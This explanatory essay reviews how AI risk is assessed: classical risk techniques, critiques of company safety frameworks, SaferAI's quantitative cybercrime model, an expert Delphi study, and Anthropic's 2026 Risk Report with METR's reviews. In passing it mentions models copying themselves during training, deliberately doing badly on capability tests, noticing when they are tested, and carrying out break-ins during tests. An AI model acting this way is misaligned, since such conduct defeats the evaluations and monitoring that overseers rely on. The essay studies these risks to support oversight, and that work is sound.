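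To address this difficulty, Khlaaf proposes assessing general-purpose AI models one use at a time, because they have too many possible uses to assess all at once. Developers of self-driving cars do the same when they define the conditions in which a car should operate, since a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. This makes sense for a model that helps doctors or lawyers. It is less useful for some catastrophic risks, such as a model copying itself during training, because these can arise before anyone has decided how to use the model.

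Even when a company can't estimate a risk, it may be able to prepare for it. IEC says that recognising an uncertainty lets people set up early warnings and build resilience. A team might have no idea how likely a model is to copy itself, but could still check whether anyone would notice and who would have the authority to shut it down.

### False confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews versions of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated from December 2023 to March 2025. These documents set out how a company will manage severe risks from its models. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, published the review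 in April 2025 as the authors' own view.

Collman and colleagues say that the frameworks almost entirely fail to address four questions:

- What is the chance that the company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability?
- What is the chance that it fails to detect one?
- What is the chance that it cannot provide adequate safeguards?
- How much risk remains after it has applied all the available safeguards?

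These questions matter because small chances of failure add up. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and there is a 10% chance the company never thought to look for it. If the company did look, there is a 10% chance that its tests missed the capability, and if they found it, a 10% chance that the safeguards are inadequate. The company then handles the capability properly in about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of cases. Someone who looked only at the safeguards would put the figure at 90%.

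None of the five frameworks included a process for estimating such probabilities. Collman and colleagues contrast this with NASA, which often publishes estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. They also object to companies leaving out risks on the grounds that the risks are poorly understood, as Anthropic did when it left highly persuasive AI out of its framework's commitments. They say Anthropic could justify the omission by showing that the risk was below a stated level, but not by saying that it did not understand the risk.

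This is mainly a criticism of how the companies manage risk. A risk assessor would ordinarily ask the four questions, and the first three could be the inputs to an OR gate in a fault tree. In that sense, the review supports using more of the techniques. It also shows that companies can be overconfident when they use capability thresholds, which are an AI-specific method and not one of these techniques.

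However, the first question is also a difficulty for the techniques. A bow-tie or a risk register contains only the dangers that someone has thought of, and its length is little indication of how many are missing. A company could get some idea by checking past incidents against its register. If 3 of 20 incidents involved a danger that was not on the register, the register was incomplete. But this check would measure how well the company anticipates ordinary incidents, and the company might be much worse at anticipating a catastrophe.

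Khlaaf is concerned that AI developers borrow terms from safety and security engineering without doing the work those terms imply. In cybersecurity, for example, "red teaming" means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, people use the term for trying to make a model produce harmful output, which Khlaaf says is closer to stress testing. Someone who reads that a company has red-teamed its model may wrongly conclude that the company could stop a real attack. A bow-tie diagram could mislead people in the same way if they associate it with the standards of the oil or aviation industries.

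Hiring experienced risk analysts, as Koessler and Schuett recommend, would help with the problems that come from a lack of skill. But even a skilled analyst can't use an FMEA of separate components to find out how a whole AI system will behave, or do much about a company that doesn't want to hear bad news. Collman and colleagues argue that competition gives companies a strong incentive to avoid honest estimates, because these could discourage investors and lead governments to intervene. Publishing the assessment or having outsiders carry it out would address this incentive more directly than choosing a better technique.

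The critics also disagree with each other about putting numbers on risk. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish probabilities, even if they are guesses, so that others can challenge them. Khlaaf says that developers cannot quantify new kinds of AI failure the way engineers quantify failures in industrial control systems. A company could partly satisfy both by publishing wide ranges and saying which figures come from data and which from judgement. Satisfying Khlaaf would be harder if the company used those figures to claim that its model was safe.

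### Safety cases and capability evaluations

AI companies already use two methods that may seem better suited to the problem. One is capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, and so provides direct evidence about that model. But Collman and colleagues point out that an evaluation only establishes a minimum level of capability. The model may turn out to be more capable when someone trains it further or finds a better way to use it, and a highly capable model might deliberately do badly on the test. An evaluation also covers only the capabilities the company has thought to test.

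A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. AI researchers took a strong interest in safety cases even though IEC 31010 already offered 42 techniques. One attraction is that a safety case can combine many kinds of evidence to support a conclusion about the whole system. Most IEC 31010 techniques cover only part of an assessment, although some, such as fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation, can also produce an overall estimate.

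The two approaches complement each other. A company arguing that its model won't help terrorists make a biological weapon still has to work out how terrorists might use the model. It could do this with a fault tree or STPA, use evaluations to test what the model can do, and cite all the results as evidence in the safety case. If the company overlooks a danger during the analysis, it will probably leave that danger out of the safety case too. Khlaaf recommends both STPA and safety cases.

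Safety cases for AI are also at an early stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which supports their use, says that researchers still need to develop the methodology and do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future systems. Companies and regulators would need enough staff and expertise to review the arguments.

Companies are unlikely to meet a demanding standard in any case. Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, suggests that such a standard might require a company to keep its total existential risk below 0.25% over its lifetime. To show that it had met this limit, a company would need to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, and IEC warns that conventional techniques may not help with such estimates.

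## Trials of the techniques on AI and their uptake

Koessler and Schuett preferred qualitative techniques and left out Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation, which they thought cross-impact analysis could replace. Khlaaf doubts that developers can put numbers on new kinds of AI failure. SaferAI, a research organisation, argues in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) that numerical models should be central to AI risk management, as they are in nuclear power and aviation. It argues that developers can build these models from fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks.

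Their reasons for using numbers are mostly practical. A company can rank scenarios, compare them with risks in other industries, identify the step where AI adds most to the danger and put safeguards there, and state how confident it is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that a numerical prediction is much easier to refute than a prediction of a "significant" rise. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the next year's figures show nothing close to it, someone can look for the error.

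Touzet and colleagues criticize AI companies' reliance on capability thresholds. They argue that a capability is a source of risk and not the risk itself. A test score doesn't show who would misuse the model, how often, against whom or with what damage, so they would use it as one input to a risk model. A company that uses only the score can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

They answer the complexity objection by modelling the dependencies between parts with Bayesian networks or with copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. They also warn against trusting a figure because it looks precise. For example, a model that treats every phishing attempt as independent will underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from the first hundred failures.

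Older industries are only a partial precedent for AI companies. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that figure because they design the parts and have decades of records. All five industries that Touzet and colleagues examined also rely on firm guarantees against the worst events. Touzet and colleagues concede that developers can't yet give such guarantees for AI models, because nobody designs the models' inner workings by hand. For now, AI companies would have to rely on probability estimates alone, with much less data than an airline has.

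Touzet and colleagues give a short AI example for each of the classical techniques. Their fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election shows how easy it is to get the logic gates wrong. Read literally, the tree reaches that event if fakes are convincing and oversight fails, or if targeted delivery succeeds on its own, although without the fakes there would be nothing to deliver. An analyst who put numbers on the tree would probably overstate the risk. Touzet and colleagues also describe a fuller attempt from 2017, in which Barrett and Baum drew fault trees for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI but put no numbers on them.

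### SaferAI's cyber study

SaferAI tried its approach on cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, chose nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a well-resourced state, with ransomware, data theft and sabotage of infrastructure in between. They calculated the expected damage in a year as:

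*number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

In an invented example, 100 attackers each try 20 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 25%, the damage rises to about $49 million. Errors also multiply, so someone who overestimates every factor by 50% gets a total about five times the true figure.

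To estimate the chance of success, the team split each attack into stages, all of which the attacker has to complete. Experts estimated the chance of completing each stage, assuming the attacker had completed the one before. This deals with much of the dependence that spoiled the first calculation for the tank. The method is exact if completing one stage means the attacker has also completed all the earlier ones, and otherwise it is usually an approximation. The team had also considered a full attack tree, the security version of a fault tree, but it would have needed too many estimates, and there was too little data about particular networks.

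The team first used threat reports, case studies and expert review to estimate each scenario as it would be without useful AI. It then considered how the factors would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

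The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the Delphi study, and nine took part. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Even this one scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, and every estimate included a lowest and highest plausible value. After the first round, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop, which classic Delphi studies avoid, and then estimated again.

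The experts disagreed most on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and disagreed more as the AI's tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. But one expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI on one factor. With only nine experts, such slips can affect the overall results.

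For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer in the roles of five different specialists. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts also estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some places more than ten times as large. The simulated estimates for the other scenarios may therefore be too low, or the nine human experts may have been too pessimistic, and no data yet exist to show which.

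The team then linked the estimates in a Bayesian network and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run drew all its values from a single expert's answers, which preserved any tendency for an expert to be pessimistic about several factors at once. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it, and the increase was largest for phishing. None of the four factors was the main driver in every scenario.

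The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the models indicated that AI reduced the risk. The simulated experts' stated reason was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. However, Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average. For quantities, the average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. For example, baseline values of 1, 10 and 100 give an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to 6 to 18, the average drops to 12, even though the higher most likely value implies that AI helps the attacker. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI reduced risk, and the same effect may have made some of the increases smaller.

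Other simplifications push the estimates up. The model assumes that attackers get past all of an AI company's safeguards and that defenders do not improve. It also cannot estimate the risk from an attack that nobody carries out today, because the baseline number of attackers is zero and multiplying zero gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is an example of the novelty objection. They also say that their method may capture rare, enormous losses poorly. They suggest using the results to compare scenarios and set priorities, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

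### What has happened to the estimates since

The study's "current" AI dates from October 2025, when the best scores the team used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. Murray and colleagues expected further progress, so they also included a second setting in which AI can reliably do every benchmark task. Total risk was much higher still in that setting.

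After another year of rapid progress, the second setting is probably closer to the present than the first. It is also the top of the scale, so once AI systems can solve everything in both benchmarks, the risk model produces the same result for any more capable system. Someone would then have to choose harder tasks and consult the experts again.

Because the formula starts from the number of human attackers, it also leaves out harm that involves none, such as the four break-ins that Anthropic's models have since carried out during tests. A risk model for such accidents would need a different first factor, perhaps the number of test runs that can reach the internet.

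SaferAI intends its method to work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of human control as well. Cybercrime suits it better, because it happens constantly and leaves at least some records. For rarer harms, other researchers have made conditional estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti, who estimated how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become if AI made a given share of students able to do the necessary laboratory work. Righetti and John Halstead have made similar estimates for AI-enabled computer worms. Such estimates can be useful before anyone knows whether the condition holds, and a laboratory trial could test whether it does.

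Wisakanto and colleagues place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of using exact figures, then apply a risk matrix with ten levels. Broad bands make it easier for experts to agree, but a safeguard could cut a risk substantially without moving it to a lower band.

### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. It asked far more people much broader questions, with 272 experts taking part in late 2025. The team first took a list of 24 risks from an existing taxonomy and then ran the Delphi study, the order Koessler and Schuett had suggested.

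For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the probability stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

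These figures are less startling given the broad definition of a catastrophe, which includes more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things like privacy and democratic norms. Single hurricanes have caused over $100 billion in damage. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the true cost were $500 billion a year and AI raised it by 4%, the extra damage would reach $100 billion in five years. The 21.5% is not an estimate of the risk of several million deaths, which was Koessler and Schuett's example of a catastrophe.

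Saeri and colleagues point out that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different harms in mind. If two experts both answered 10%, one could have been thinking of a financial loss and the other of a pandemic.

The percentages can't simply be combined either. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. But the categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If they overlapped completely, the chance based on the experts' figures would be only 21.5%.

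The 95% confidence interval for the highest risk, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how precisely the study measured average opinion. More experts would narrow the interval without making the opinion more accurate. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is better evidence about priorities, although the top two risks, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, had the same average severity.

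The agreement does show that serious concern is common among people who work on AI in universities, governments and large companies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, goes further, saying that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as intolerable under most established frameworks. That conclusion is fair if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less clearly so if it is $100 billion in damage, which a government might accept in return for large enough benefits.

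### Law and company frameworks

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to much of what SaferAI wants, including modelling systemic risks and estimating their probability and severity. They may give these estimates in words or numbers, for example as a risk matrix or a probability distribution, so a company could meet the requirement with either a Bayesian network or a table listing a risk as "unlikely" and "high impact".

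California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their approach to incorporating international standards. It doesn't name IEC 31010 or specify which standards count. Even a company that chose IEC 31010 would have to choose among the standard's techniques. Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a level of risk that every company must stay below. Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators set one, require developers to model their risks, and have independent experts audit the results.

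Company frameworks have mostly taken a different approach. According to Touzet and colleagues, they rely on capability thresholds, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to add safety cases. Touzet and colleagues consider safety cases a poor substitute for risk models, because someone arguing that a system is safe looks for enough evidence to support the claim and may never list the ways it could fail.

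Companies can also change their frameworks. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and for writing a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility may be reasonable for a company whose rivals have made no such promise, but it also means that an unfavourable risk assessment commits Anthropic to less than it once did.

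### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good example of how a company now reasons about risk. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, makes eight main claims, several with a likelihood in words. For example, it describes severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and the company as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists.

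None of the main headings in that part names an IEC 31010 technique, and the form is closer to a safety case. But the logic is partly that of a fault tree, because a catastrophe requires both a misaligned model and the failure of the safeguards. The two probabilities are hard to multiply because they are given in words. If misalignment is "very unlikely" and the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work, and those phrases mean 5% and 60%, the chance of a misaligned model and failed safeguards is 2%. If they mean 1% and 75%, it is 0.25%, one-eighth as high.

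Anthropic bases its rating of "very unlikely" on four grounds, each of which it treats as supporting only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely": its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of those models. Several moderate grounds can support a strong conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic also notes that models may notice they are being tested more often than it believes. That would weaken its assessment of the current models and probably its experience with earlier ones too, like the shared electrical fault in the tank example.

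METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples included only in Anthropic's internal version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight because it relied only on that internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

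A single rating of "low" doesn't show whether a risk is low because the controls are reliable or because they are seldom needed. A tank may rarely overflow because its automatic shutoff is reliable or because the pump seldom runs too long, and in the second case the owner should worry as soon as the pump is used more. Koessler and Schuett's vulnerability matrix would expose this weakness, because a risk with a global consequence and doubtful controls would get the highest priority even if a catastrophe was currently unlikely.

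METR had much more access for its second review, including to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic and METR thus agreed about the risk but differed over the capability threshold, which supports SaferAI's point that the two are separate questions.

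The tests behind such thresholds are also becoming less informative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company kept its "low" rating for automated research but was less confident in it than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The post also reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous use, and revised its rating for some chemical and biological risks as a result. Anyone carrying out an FMEA of the filters would have had to consider how such a gap would be noticed, but it is impossible to say whether this would have led Anthropic to find the gap sooner.

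Outsiders still have trouble checking any of these ratings. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but an outsider cannot compare them with another company's.

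There is little sign so far that a formal risk estimate has changed a major decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that, to improve safety, they had slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Cotra describes this as a response to a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved.
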